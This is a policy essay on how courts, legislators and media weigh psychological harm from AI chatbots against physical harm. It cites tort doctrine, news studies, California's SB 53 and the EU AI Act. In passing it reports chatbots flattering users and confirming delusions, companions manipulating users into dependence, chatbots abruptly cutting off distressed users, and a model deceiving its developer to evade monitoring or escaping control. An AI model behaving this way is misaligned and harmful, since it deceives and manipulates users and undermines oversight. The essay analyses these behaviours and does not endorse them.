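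For judges, the more important advantage is that physical harm is, on average, easier to verify. The Restatement counts damage to property as physical harm, so a dented car falls in the same category as a broken arm. That grouping makes more sense as a way to identify harms judges can check than as a theory of the mind. Maryland's highest court explained in 1979 that "physical" in its rule meant an injury "capable of objective determination".

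Petrov's account explains why the line has lasted better than it justifies keeping it. The finding about children could equally support the critics, because an intuition that comes easily may be the bias they complain about. A shortcut is also justified only when avoiding its mistakes would cost more than the mistakes themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts receive 1,000 distress claims, 600 of them genuine, and that each trial costs everyone involved a total of $30,000. Trying every case would cost $30 million. It would deliver $6 million to genuine claimants if each of their losses is worth $10,000, but $120 million if each is worth $200,000.

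Those figures support rejecting small claims, including claims for small bruises, but they give no reason to reject claims for grave distress. A minimum level of severity would therefore be a better test than whether the injury is mental or physical. Petrov accepts that courts should replace the distinction if they find a better one. Persad (2016), in *Law, Science, and the Injured Mind*, goes further and argues for replacing the two-way split with something more nuanced, while allowing that the law may have good reasons to treat some injuries differently from others.

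### What chat transcripts can prove

The Restatement describes emotional harm as "easier for an individual to feign, to exaggerate, or to imagine". Chat transcripts weaken this worry, though more in some cases than in others. In many older cases nobody recorded the event that caused the distress, but a chatbot can leave a dated record of everything both sides wrote.

The chat record is most useful against outright fakery. A woman who decides in December to sue cannot go back and add messages to her March chats saying she cancelled on a friend. The record also shows how the chatbot replied, which may help the company if the chatbot repeatedly urged her to phone her sister. It is less useful against exaggeration, because people dramatise and role-play in chats, and it can't show how she would have fared with a better-designed chatbot or none.

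So a claim about a chatbot can have better evidence of what happened than most distress claims, but no better evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot. Many physical claims have that second problem too, such as those over cancers with several possible causes. To use the transcripts, the woman would also have to give her most private conversations to the company's lawyers, and some people with genuine claims would rather not sue than do that.

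### Too many claims, too much money

Even honest claims can be too numerous for courts to handle. In *Emotional Distress in Tort Law*, Rabin distinguishes two worries that lawyers often merge. "Floodgates" refers to an endless series of similar lawsuits once courts allow the first. "Crushing liability" refers to an enormous total bill, which could come from a single event. The early exceptions for mishandled bodies and false death telegrams avoided both problems because such mistakes were rare.

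Many chatbot users express distress. Ni and Yang's *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users explicitly or implicitly express suicidal planning or intent. With the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in July 2025, that is about 1.05 million people a week. Many of them will have been in distress before they used ChatGPT, so the figure is not an estimate of how many people it harmed. But each of the 1.05 million has a transcript showing great suffering and a chatbot's replies, which creates the floodgates problem. If one in a hundred sued, a single week's users would produce about 10,500 cases. Grey believes the ordinary rules of evidence and causation would keep the numbers down. They probably would eventually, but companies and courts would first have to pay to sort the cases.

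The fear of crushing liability comes largely from asbestos litigation. The wave of bankruptcies it caused was behind the worry in *Metro-North* about compensating people who feared illness but were not yet ill. Rabin gives a second example, a faulty cable in an implanted heart device. The manufacturer linked it to 13 deaths, but about 150,000 people had the cable inside them and good reason to be afraid. An AI company could create a similar situation by shutting down an AI companion or changing its personality, because all its users would lose the companion they knew on the same day.

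This worry depends on how much money the defendant has. A few large awards might bankrupt a small companion-app company, but the biggest AI developers could keep paying for much longer. If money does run short, the fair rule is to pay the worst-off first, and they may not be the physically injured. Courts can also limit the number of claims without refusing them all. In *Norfolk & Western Railway v. Ayers* (2003), the US Supreme Court let workers who already had asbestosis, a lung disease, claim damages for their fear of cancer. The psychiatric diagnosis that some states already require could serve as a similar condition for chatbot users, though it would exclude people whose only loss was their friendships.

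Rabin finds a different concern behind the limits on bystanders' claims, that liability would be out of proportion to the defendant's fault. Almost every fatal accident devastates several relatives, so a moment's bad driving could lead to many lawsuits. A software company is even more exposed, because one careless update reaches every user. The argument is persuasive for honest mistakes, but much weaker when a company had evidence that its product was making people ill and didn't fix it.

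Rabin explains these limits without endorsing all of them. He says ordinary people would find it odd to compensate a near miss on the road but not decades of reasonable dread after toxic exposure. In a 2024 review for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend each other's work, Cristina Tilley describes a newer article by Rabin. It traces compensation for non-physical harm back to 1348, when a man swung a hatchet at a tavernkeeper and missed, and a court made him pay compensation. That history makes it harder to present claims for non-physical harm alone as a modern indulgence.

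### Speech and adult choice

Chatbots harm people mostly through words, and American law protects words strongly. In *The case for treating adults as adults*, the free-speech organisation FIRE applies this to lawsuits by adults who say they suffered delusions and emotional trauma because of ChatGPT. FIRE regards a chatbot as an expressive tool whose user decides what to ask and what to do with the answer. It points out that courts have long refused to hold musicians or broadcasters liable for the psychological effects of their work on willing audiences. It warns that if these lawsuits succeeded, companies would have to treat every adult as though they were on suicide watch.

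A lower weight has a basis in First Amendment law. *Listeners' Choices* (Grimmelmann, 2019) finds that First Amendment doctrine consistently respects what willing listeners choose to hear. The Supreme Court has also protected speech that its target never wanted to hear. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it threw out a $5 million jury award to a father who had sued the Westboro Baptist Church for picketing his son's military funeral with hateful signs. *First Amendment Contradictions* (2022) quotes Goldberg, who traces the line between speech and conduct partly to the notion that pure speech directly causes only emotional harm. If courts gave emotional harm full weight, people could sue over a great deal of ordinary speech.

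One reply is that *Snyder* involved public protest, whereas a companion is a commercial product talking to one customer in private. Courts have only begun to test whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. Another reply is that some rules, such as those on age checks or late-night notifications, mostly don't target what companions say, unlike a rule against expressing jealousy. Respect for adult choice also supports warnings, because the woman agreed to some pleasant conversation without being told what a year of it might do.

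FIRE's argument is a reason to limit liability for speech whatever harm the speech causes, so it doesn't support ranking a psychological injury below a physical one. If a chatbot's words are protected, that protection could defeat a family's claim over a suicide as well as a user's claim over months of despair.

### Whether liability would make chatbots worse

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that lawsuits would hurt the people they are meant to protect. Companies cannot reliably predict which users will harm themselves. If any conversation might end up in a lawsuit, a company's safest policy is to give a crisis line number at the first sign of sadness or end the chat. Some users would then feel ashamed, stop confiding in anyone, or move to services with less oversight. Miers and Yeh therefore want lawmakers to consider shielding companies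 from liability.

They point to a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. These accounts deserve weight, but they are self-reports, and the study could not include anyone who had died. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* concedes that self-reports have limits and supports the proposal with a precedent. In the 1990s, a court ruling put websites at greater risk of liability if they moderated users' posts than if they did not. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

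Ni and Yang use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the injury that a clumsy refusal could cause. In one anonymised post, a user described feeling "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted. The interruption left the user distressed and isolated when their need was greatest. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist abandoning a client without warning, which professional ethics forbids.

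Ni and Yang would keep limits on what chatbots discuss but change how chatbots present them. A chatbot would explain early on that safety rules limit what it can discuss. If a dangerous subject came up, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, state the limit plainly and say that the user had done nothing wrong. It would then offer next steps, such as drafting a message to someone they trust or planning a call to a helpline. This seems sensible, but Ni and Yang present it as a hypothesis to test, and their case rests on users' reports and an analogy with therapy.

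California now requires chatbot providers to have a protocol for suicidal users before they allow conversations about mental health. Miers and Yeh predict that such laws will lead chatbots to cut off more conversations, and Techdirt agrees, but neither compares how chatbots behaved before and after the law took effect. The argument that these laws backfire is therefore a plausible but untested forecast about companies' incentives. A good test would count how often chatbots end conversations with distressed users in states with and without such a law, and follow what those users do next.

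The forecast also leaves out part of those incentives. A family can sue when a user dies, but if a chatbot cuts off a thousand people who then spend a miserable night, the limited-duty rules leave almost none of them with a claim. Because the law gives their distress so little weight, a cautious lawyer would tell the company to cut people off. Making companies liable for careless refusals too would change that advice, although some companies might respond by avoiding emotional subjects altogether.

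A broad shield would protect companies that built no hand-off to human help as well as those that built a careful one. Lawmakers could instead limit the protection to companies that meet a published standard. The comparison with Section 230 is also loose, because that law deals with what other people post, while a chatbot generates its own replies.

### Whether the harm matters less or courts handle it badly

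Defenders of a lower legal weight often conflate the claim that psychological harm matters less than physical harm with the claim that courts are a poor tool for dealing with it. Nearly everything above supports only the second claim. Petrov explicitly wants judges who rely on the distinction between physical and emotional harm to make clear that they are not belittling emotional harm. Rabin's constraints concern numbers, money and fairness to defendants. FIRE accepts that words can harm adults and denies only that every harm belongs in court.

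Goldberg comes closest to making the first claim, but a duty of self-care determines who should bear a loss, not how large it is. A man who breaks his leg through his own carelessness is no less injured than one whose leg is broken by someone else. To show that distress matters less, a defender of the claim would need evidence that it lowers well-being by less or for a shorter time, perhaps because of hedonic adaptation, the tendency of well-being to drift back towards its earlier level. Such evidence would justify recording a smaller loss, but it could not justify giving less weight to equal losses.

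If the problem is with the courts, better remedies might fix some of it. In *The Restoration Remedy in Private Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat propose that damages should go directly towards restoring what the defendant impaired, instead of paying the victim cash for the resulting feelings. A court might order a chatbot company to pay for the isolated woman's therapy, or for help in rebuilding a social life. The court would not have to put a price on her loneliness, and people would have little reason to fake harm if they received therapy instead of cash.

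Regulators avoid several of these difficulties. An agency writing a design rule for AI companions doesn't need to know whether one user is lying, only how the design affects users on average, and its rule won't bankrupt a company through thousands of separate awards. Doubts about juries therefore give the agency no reason to discount psychological harm. The arguments about speech and backfiring still apply. Miers and Yeh expect California's statute to produce the same blunt refusals they expect from lawsuits.

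## The case that chatbot harms already get too much attention

Some commentators think a few deaths have set off headlines, lawsuits and new laws before anyone knows how often chatbots hurt people. They are right about the gap in knowledge. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the real-world effect of chatbots on young people's suicide risk remains unknown. Nearly all the studies it reviews sent chatbots single messages written by researchers, which reveals little about how months of conversation affect a teenager. But the effect could turn out to be large, so the gap alone doesn't show that the attention is excessive.

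### How the news covers mental health crises

The most detailed evidence on press coverage comes from *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026). The researchers searched Google News for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI companion" combined with words such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "hospitalization", and screened the first 100 results of each search. They kept 71 articles that described a specific person whose mental health had collapsed around the time they used a chatbot. These articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, covered 36 cases, about two articles per case.

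The researchers could classify the outcome in 61 articles. Of these, 35 (57%) reported a suicide and 12 (20%) a psychiatric hospitalisation. These are percentages of articles, so a suicide that five outlets covered counts five times. Of the 21 articles about children, 19 reported a death, compared with 17 of the 35 articles about adults under 65.

Journalists had little independent evidence. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of the 61 articles, and only one article relied on police or medical records. Forty-five named the chatbot's behaviour as the main cause. Only 4 of the full 71 mentioned any alternative explanation, such as an existing illness or stress in the person's life.

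Journalists mostly hedged their claims about causes, although the researchers had expected many articles to claim more than their evidence supported. The most common wording was "alleged", which appeared in 33 of the 61 articles, while 14 said the chatbot "contributed to" the crisis and 5 said it "caused" it. An article about the study for general readers, which Stuff republished, emphasizes the stronger wording more and concludes that the coverage gives a "distorted but influential picture". The distortion seems to come mainly from the explanations that journalists left out.

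The study can't show that the press neglects milder harms, because the researchers searched for severe ones. An article about someone who slowly lost touch with friends might contain none of the search terms, and they would have excluded it anyway because it described no crisis. They also had no count of users to compare with the 36 cases, so their figures don't show how common such crises are.

Lawsuits help explain which cases became news. Of the 45 articles with usable information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and Chung and colleagues suggest that court filings give journalists a ready-made story with supporting documents. If so, the limited-duty rules may partly explain the press's focus on death, because they discourage lawsuits over distress alone and so leave journalists with fewer filings about it.

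Selective stories can still be a good reason to start investigating. The article in Stuff compares the chatbot cases to thalidomide, a drug that individual reports linked to birth defects before formal studies confirmed the link. But the worst cases often come to light first because they are the hardest to miss, so they are a poor guide to what happens to most users. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* criticizes the television host John Oliver for citing a study of young people who use chatbots for mental health support without mentioning that over 90% of them found it helpful. That is a fair complaint about balance, even if such self-reports prove unreliable.

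### Earlier alarms over new media

A moral panic is a sudden surge of concern about a perceived threat to society's values. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* likens the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death to earlier ones. Parents sued Ozzy Osbourne in 1985 over a song, the makers of the video game *EverQuest* in 2002, and Netflix in 2021 over the series *13 Reasons Why*. Those lawsuits generally failed, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because the families struggled to prove what had caused the deaths. Researchers later concluded that watching the Netflix series did not predict youth suicide.

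The article warns that "moral panics also love tragic anecdotes." It accepts that chatbots may cause real problems for some young people, and asks researchers to decide in advance what evidence would prove or disprove this. It therefore objects to legislating early, but still wants chatbot harms to get more attention from researchers.

Similar alarms long predate chatbots. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Critics in the eighteenth century had worried about addiction to novels, and in the twentieth century a US task force named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour. In each case a new pastime spread quickly and took up more of young people's leisure. Adults tended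 to assume that it affected everyone in the same way, and linked it to other problems of the time.

Orben describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, politicians hand the problem to scientists, and the scientists start from scratch because they treat each technology as unlike the last. Their answers come too late to guide policy, and by then people are worrying about something newer. Orben thinks this cycle wastes effort and delays policies that would help ensure that technology benefits society, but that doesn't mean the worries were unfounded.

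Chatbots fit much of this pattern, and the record of past alarms is a reason to be sceptical of early claims. How sceptical to be depends on which of those alarms one counts as false. Freethink includes social media among them, and says flatly that it does not lead to poor mental health in young people. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) cite "ample evidence" that it can bring on symptoms of depression and addiction, and see it as a lesson in how safety rules should adapt. Social media is the most recent precedent, but it can't settle the argument about chatbots because the two sides disagree about whether it harms mental health.

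The comparison is also weaker for chatbots because they answer back. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, accept much of it. They regard "AI psychosis" as a familiar illness in a new setting, noting that people with psychosis have long worked radio, television and films into their delusions. But they add that "Books and films do not converse". A chatbot can confirm a user's delusion, which a song can't do for someone who believes it contains a message meant for them. Many chatbots are also prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with and flattering the user. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, add that chatbots mirror users' feelings and are always available. They offer these differences as ideas to test and don't claim that chatbots cause psychosis.

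In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of AI companion users, 35% said their bot sometimes agrees with them too much, and 15% said it makes them feel less in touch with reality. The second answer could describe anything from losing track of time to a delusion, so it is weak evidence of serious harm.

A chatbot's operator, unlike a band, may also receive written warning that someone is in danger. Freethink concedes that Setzer's chatbot "failed to warn anyone" that he was contemplating suicide, and that a lawyer might argue this was negligent.

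None of this shows that the harm is common. Masley, a self-described critic of AI, argues that a billion weekly users must include many people who already had delusions, though he calls his figures very rough guesses. Interactivity makes it more plausible that chatbots can cause harm that songs could not, but only data on users can show how often this happens.

### Whether "safety" now covers too much

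Another argument for this position concerns the word "safety". In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. In the 1970s, for instance, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. The word later came to cover milder acts, including unintended and one-off ones, and new settings such as offices and the internet.

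Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the same has happened to "safety". In safety science, the discipline behind standards for machinery and cars, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant death, injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma. They say people who work on AI have widened the term to cover new kinds of harm, such as social injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on mood and emotional well-being.

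Such stretching could make a problem look bigger without any change in users' lives. If a company began to log every conversation that left someone sad as a safety incident, its incident count would jump. Using one word for a bad evening and a suicide may also make the suicide sound less grave. But a wider concept can help people recognise suffering they used to overlook. Fearnley and Habli describe both effects and don't say whether the change is good or bad overall.

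Some of the sharpest complaints they quote aren't about psychological harm. John Tasioulas, who directed an AI ethics institute at Oxford, objected that a declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", citing human rights and the UN's development goals as examples. Someone could agree with him and still think a chatbot that makes its users depressed is unsafe.

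In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Habli and eight colleagues defend roughly that view. They argue that AI safety should cover psychological as well as physical harm, but leave out systemic harms such as the erosion of democracy, which engineers have no workable way to assess. Safety engineers already study mental strain, but mostly because it causes accidents, as when a crowded cockpit display overloads a pilot. Fearnley and colleagues think psychological harm deserves attention even when it doesn't lead to an accident.

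They set a low bar for harm and a higher one for calling a system unsafe. Any emotional or mental suffering counts as harm, including passing frustration. A system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable, and risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. A chatbot could therefore be safe even if it often irritates people, but might be unsafe if it occasionally drives someone into severe depression. This answers most of the worry about concept creep, because an assessment can include mild harms without giving them much weight.

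But someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and *Risk of What?* gives no scale for comparing a month of despair with a broken wrist. Its worked example is a diagram of a case in which a chatbot produces abusive replies, with causes such as poor monitoring on one side, psychological harms on the other, and possible safeguards in between. An engineer could use the diagram to decide where to intervene, but not to judge how much the harm matters.

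Even this broad definition leaves out some relational harm, because Fearnley and colleagues classify social harms under ethics instead of safety. Under this definition, as under the legal tests for distress, the isolated woman's loss of her friends would not count until it made her unhappy.

### Too much attention to crises, too little to slow harm

Chatbots can get too much attention overall while some of their harms get almost none. In an invented example, users lose 1,000 WELLBYs a year to crises, including suicides, and 9,000 to gradual isolation, and harm on this scale warrants 40 hours of legislative hearings. A proportional split would give crises 4 hours and isolation 36. If legislators instead hold 50 hours of hearings and spend 48 on crises, the total is 10 hours too high, but isolation gets only 2 of the 36 hours it warrants.

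Strict proportion may be the wrong rule, because deaths are irreversible and some crises may be easier to prevent. Still, the example shows how the first and third positions could both be right about different harms. If courts and companies also neglected isolation, institutions would be systematically underweighting it, no matter how many hearings they held about suicide.

Attention to crises also tends to produce safeguards aimed at them. The specific safeguards described in the articles that Chung and colleagues collected were mostly self-harm detection, crisis prompts and parental controls. These would do little for an adult who is losing her friends but never mentions suicide. However, a company that made its chatbot less sycophantic after a death might also help isolated users.

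Polls suggest that slow harms are more prominent in the public's worries than in these news articles. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. When asked why, the largest group, 27% of them, said that AI would erode human abilities and connections. That category includes laziness and weaker thinking as well as damaged relationships. The survey took place in June 2025, three months before the earliest article in the news study, though after the first reports of Setzer's death.

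The later poll by Yam and colleagues asked about chatbots directly. In it, 36% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, slightly fewer than thought so about people who use them for loneliness. If stories about suicide were driving opinion, people might be expected to worry most about users with depression. About three in ten were unsure in each case, which is hard to reconcile with public panic.

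Young adults share this worry. On loneliness, 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than to help, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Much of that gap arises because 40% of the older group weren't sure. Among those who chose "hurt" or "help", 68% of the younger group and 74% of the older group chose "hurt". AI companion users have doubts too, and a majority in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey expect AI to increase isolation and loneliness.

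Concern has nevertheless grown quickly. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports that 43% of Americans were very concerned about this in spring 2026, up from 35% in June 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 29% to 45%. The articles in the news study appeared between those two polls, so coverage of deaths may have caused some of the rise. People may also have seen more of chatbots' effects on themselves or their friends, and the polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

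## Where AI laws and company safety policies place psychological harm

American laws on the most powerful AI models practically exclude psychological harm. The European Union's AI Act includes it only under conditions that a slow loss of friends or health will rarely meet. The newer laws on companion chatbots deal mostly with suicide.

### Laws on catastrophic risk

Three American states have passed laws on "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

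The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
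- escape the control of its developer or user

The law doesn't define "serious injury". Elsewhere it uses the narrower phrases "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" includes mental illness. But this argument would rarely matter. An update to a companion chatbot could leave 10,000 users severely depressed, 200 times the number in the definition. The risk still would not count as catastrophic, because the chatbot's affectionate messages are not a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. A court might also doubt that harm spread over 10,000 separate relationships came from a single incident.

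The reporting duty has a similar gap. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no injury, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. None of the four covers a model that deceives a user into dropping her friends.

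The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definitions. An earlier version of the New York bill used the term "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The final law lowered the required number of victims. It also specifies that a fall in share value does not count as property damage, but does not similarly specify what counts as an injury.

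An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of AI developers from 2028. The auditors will check whether a developer follows the law's rules on catastrophic risk, so they will have no reason to examine psychological harm to its users.

Supporters of these laws can fairly reply that the laws are narrow by design, and that a bill covering every harm from AI might never have passed. California's legislators named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as their concerns. The State Assembly's analysis of California's bill records several concessions to opponents, such as raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

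The laws also leave out most physical harm. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 40 people in 40 separate conversations, that would not qualify as a catastrophe under any of them. Excluding one depressed user is therefore not a discount in the sense used here, because the laws also exclude one equally harmed physical victim. They treat the two kinds of harm differently only at large scale. Enough deaths, injuries or property damage in certain kinds of incident will trigger these laws, but it is hard to construct a case in which psychological harm alone would.

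Other laws can still cover what these leave out. The RAISE Act preserves duties and remedies under existing law, and ZwillGen (2025) places SB 53 alongside separate state bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. Local governments have less freedom. California bars them from making new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, though this ban doesn't cover companion chatbots. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois goes further and reserves the regulation of AI to the state, so a city there would probably have to wait for state legislators to act on companion apps.

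### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, this harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines describe psychological harm as particularly significant because it can build up unnoticed and last a long time. This is close to the opposite of the American tort rules, under which courts treat claims of distress with suspicion.

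The guidelines give the example of a companion app that imitates human emotion, makes its users dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour. But the harms it might cause in the example are suicidal behaviour and danger to other people. The guidelines list a separate example, a chatbot that encourages suicide, under physical harm. Neither example establishes that a year of despair would be enough harm if nobody's life were in danger.

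The isolated woman from the earlier example would have an arguable case if her companion had pressed her to stay home. A regulator would need to show four things:

- the company sold or operated the system
- the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique
- the technique substantially impaired her ability to make an informed decision, and led her to decide something she otherwise wouldn't have
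- her decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to

The ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation. The Commission accepts that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earns it better ratings. But the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. It also would not cover an assistant that was merely polite and always available, no matter how lonely its user became.

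Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, duration and reversibility, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Physical harm must also be significant, and the guidelines exclude bruises and temporary discomfort. The guidelines describe severity in terms of "objective and observable effects", which could work against psychological claims if a strict regulator read it as something like the physical-symptoms test that some American courts use. A more lenient regulator could accept evidence from friends or a record of cancelled plans.

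The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it does not list loneliness.

### Serious incidents

A separate part of the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, which include death and "serious harm to a person's health". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets such harm to include a "serious psychological disease", one that keeps a person from significant life activities such as day-to-day functioning.

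The standard for physical harm is lower. A temporary impairment of a body function can be enough, without any disease. If an AI-controlled machine injures a man's hand and he can't use it for a week, his injury could qualify. If an AI system leaves a woman too anxious to go outside for a week, she would have to show a serious disease, unless she needed hospital treatment or a doctor's intervention. The wording favours the man, but the list of examples is open-ended, so she might still persuade a regulator.

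Property damage counts as serious if an object can no longer serve its purpose and the loss exceeds 5% of the purchase price. Read literally, this standard could cover a ruined laptop, even though months of distress short of illness could not count as serious harm. The guidance also tells companies to consider the scale of any harm, which should exclude most cases like the laptop.

These rules would rarely apply to AI companions anyway, because the guidance covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Its examples of indirect harm are a misread medical scan, a wrongly refused loan, a patient wrongly classed as low risk and a rejected job applicant. The high-risk rules will start to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Latvia's central bank still lists the incident guidance as a draft.

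The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published for them in 2025 counts serious harm to mental as well as physical health as such an incident, and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting it. Before release, the code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation mainly covers attempts to sway large populations or important decision-makers. A developer that follows the code might therefore have to report a user's breakdown without having tested for the behaviour that caused it, unless the developer had identified that risk itself.

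### Two criticisms of the AI Act

Przemysław Pałka, a law professor at Jagiellonian University, objects that the AI Act never defines psychological harm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow of Mental Health*, he fears that companies will define it themselves, and narrowly, because they have a financial interest in doing so. Clinicians can't easily settle the definition, because some reserve the term for trauma or severe distress while others include fear, sadness or addiction. Pałka also objects that the Act's high-risk category leaves out consumer systems such as content moderation and targeted advertising.

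Some of this criticism is out of date. The fines in the summary, €30 million or 6% of turnover, match the Commission's original proposal. The final Act allows €35 million or 7%, and replaces "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm". The Commission's guidelines now loosely define psychological harm as adverse effects on mental health and on psychological and emotional well-being, though a regulator would still have to decide how bad the effects must be. The ban also covers harm that is only reasonably likely, so a regulator can act before anyone is harmed.

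Pałka's main proposal is to protect good mental health instead of trying to define the damage. The standard would come from the World Health Organization, which describes mental health as the ability to cope with stress, work fruitfully and contribute to one's community. A product that weakened these abilities would break the rules even if no one had developed a disorder. This would make it easier to act early, but it might also cover a great many products, since even a good television series can make people less productive for a week. And it could still miss the isolated woman, who goes to work every day and copes well enough. Her best argument would be that she no longer contributes much to her community, which doesn't adequately describe the loss of her friends.

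Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that a chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over weeks, months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will prevent this kind. Under the Commission's guidelines, the timing of the harm doesn't matter for addiction-like behaviour as long as the harm is reasonably likely, which partly addresses this concern. But manipulation would still be hard to prove, because a regulator would have to find the technique in a pattern across thousands of ordinary messages.

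Krook's objection to labels is harder to answer. For most chatbots, the Act's main requirement is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Commission expects this to reduce deception, and it probably does. But the users most at risk usually know already. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot Eliza in the 1960s, was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports that users of companion chatbots typically know they aren't talking to a person and still find the relationship meaningful. Krook adds that there is growing evidence that labels can deepen trust in a system. Even if they don't, they only correct the false belief that a chatbot is a person, which the woman in the example never held.

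### Liability, online safety and consumer law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defects cause, even if nobody was careless. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user who developed clinical depression because of an AI companion's defective design could therefore claim without a physical injury, which would be difficult in much of the United States. Grief and loneliness would not qualify without a medical condition. English courts draw a similar line around psychiatric illness.

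Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm most simply, as "physical or psychological harm", with no ranking between them. But Parliament wrote the Act for search engines and for services where users encounter each other's content. As passed, it fits a persona that one Character.AI user makes for others much better than a private conversation with a chatbot that the company built itself. Its main duties on lawful content protect only children.

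The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes nearly the opposite approach. It can act against business practices that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In a 1980 policy statement, the agency said that substantial injury usually involves money, or sometimes risks to health and safety. "Emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. In a footnote, the agency allowed for possible exceptions in extreme cases where tangible injury was clearly demonstrated.

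Of these texts, the FTC's statement most clearly discounts psychological harm, because it gives emotional harm less weight as a category, whatever its size. But the agency's main example was an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes or beliefs. Clinical depression is different, and a lawyer could argue that it is a health risk. The statement also hasn't kept the agency from investigating. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

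### Laws on companion chatbots

Regulators used to consider AI companions low-risk, and Fraser and colleagues describe how quickly that changed. Australia, California and New York all introduced enforceable rules for companions between August and November 2025, after several deaths. Fraser and colleagues sort the rules into three groups, which are "locks and blocks" (such as age checks and content filters), measures against unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and duties that make companies account for what they do. They judge that no regime combines all three well. Australia, for example, has strong filters and strong accountability but does less to prevent unhealthy relationships.

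California's SB 243, as signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referrals to crisis services. For users they know to be children, operators must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

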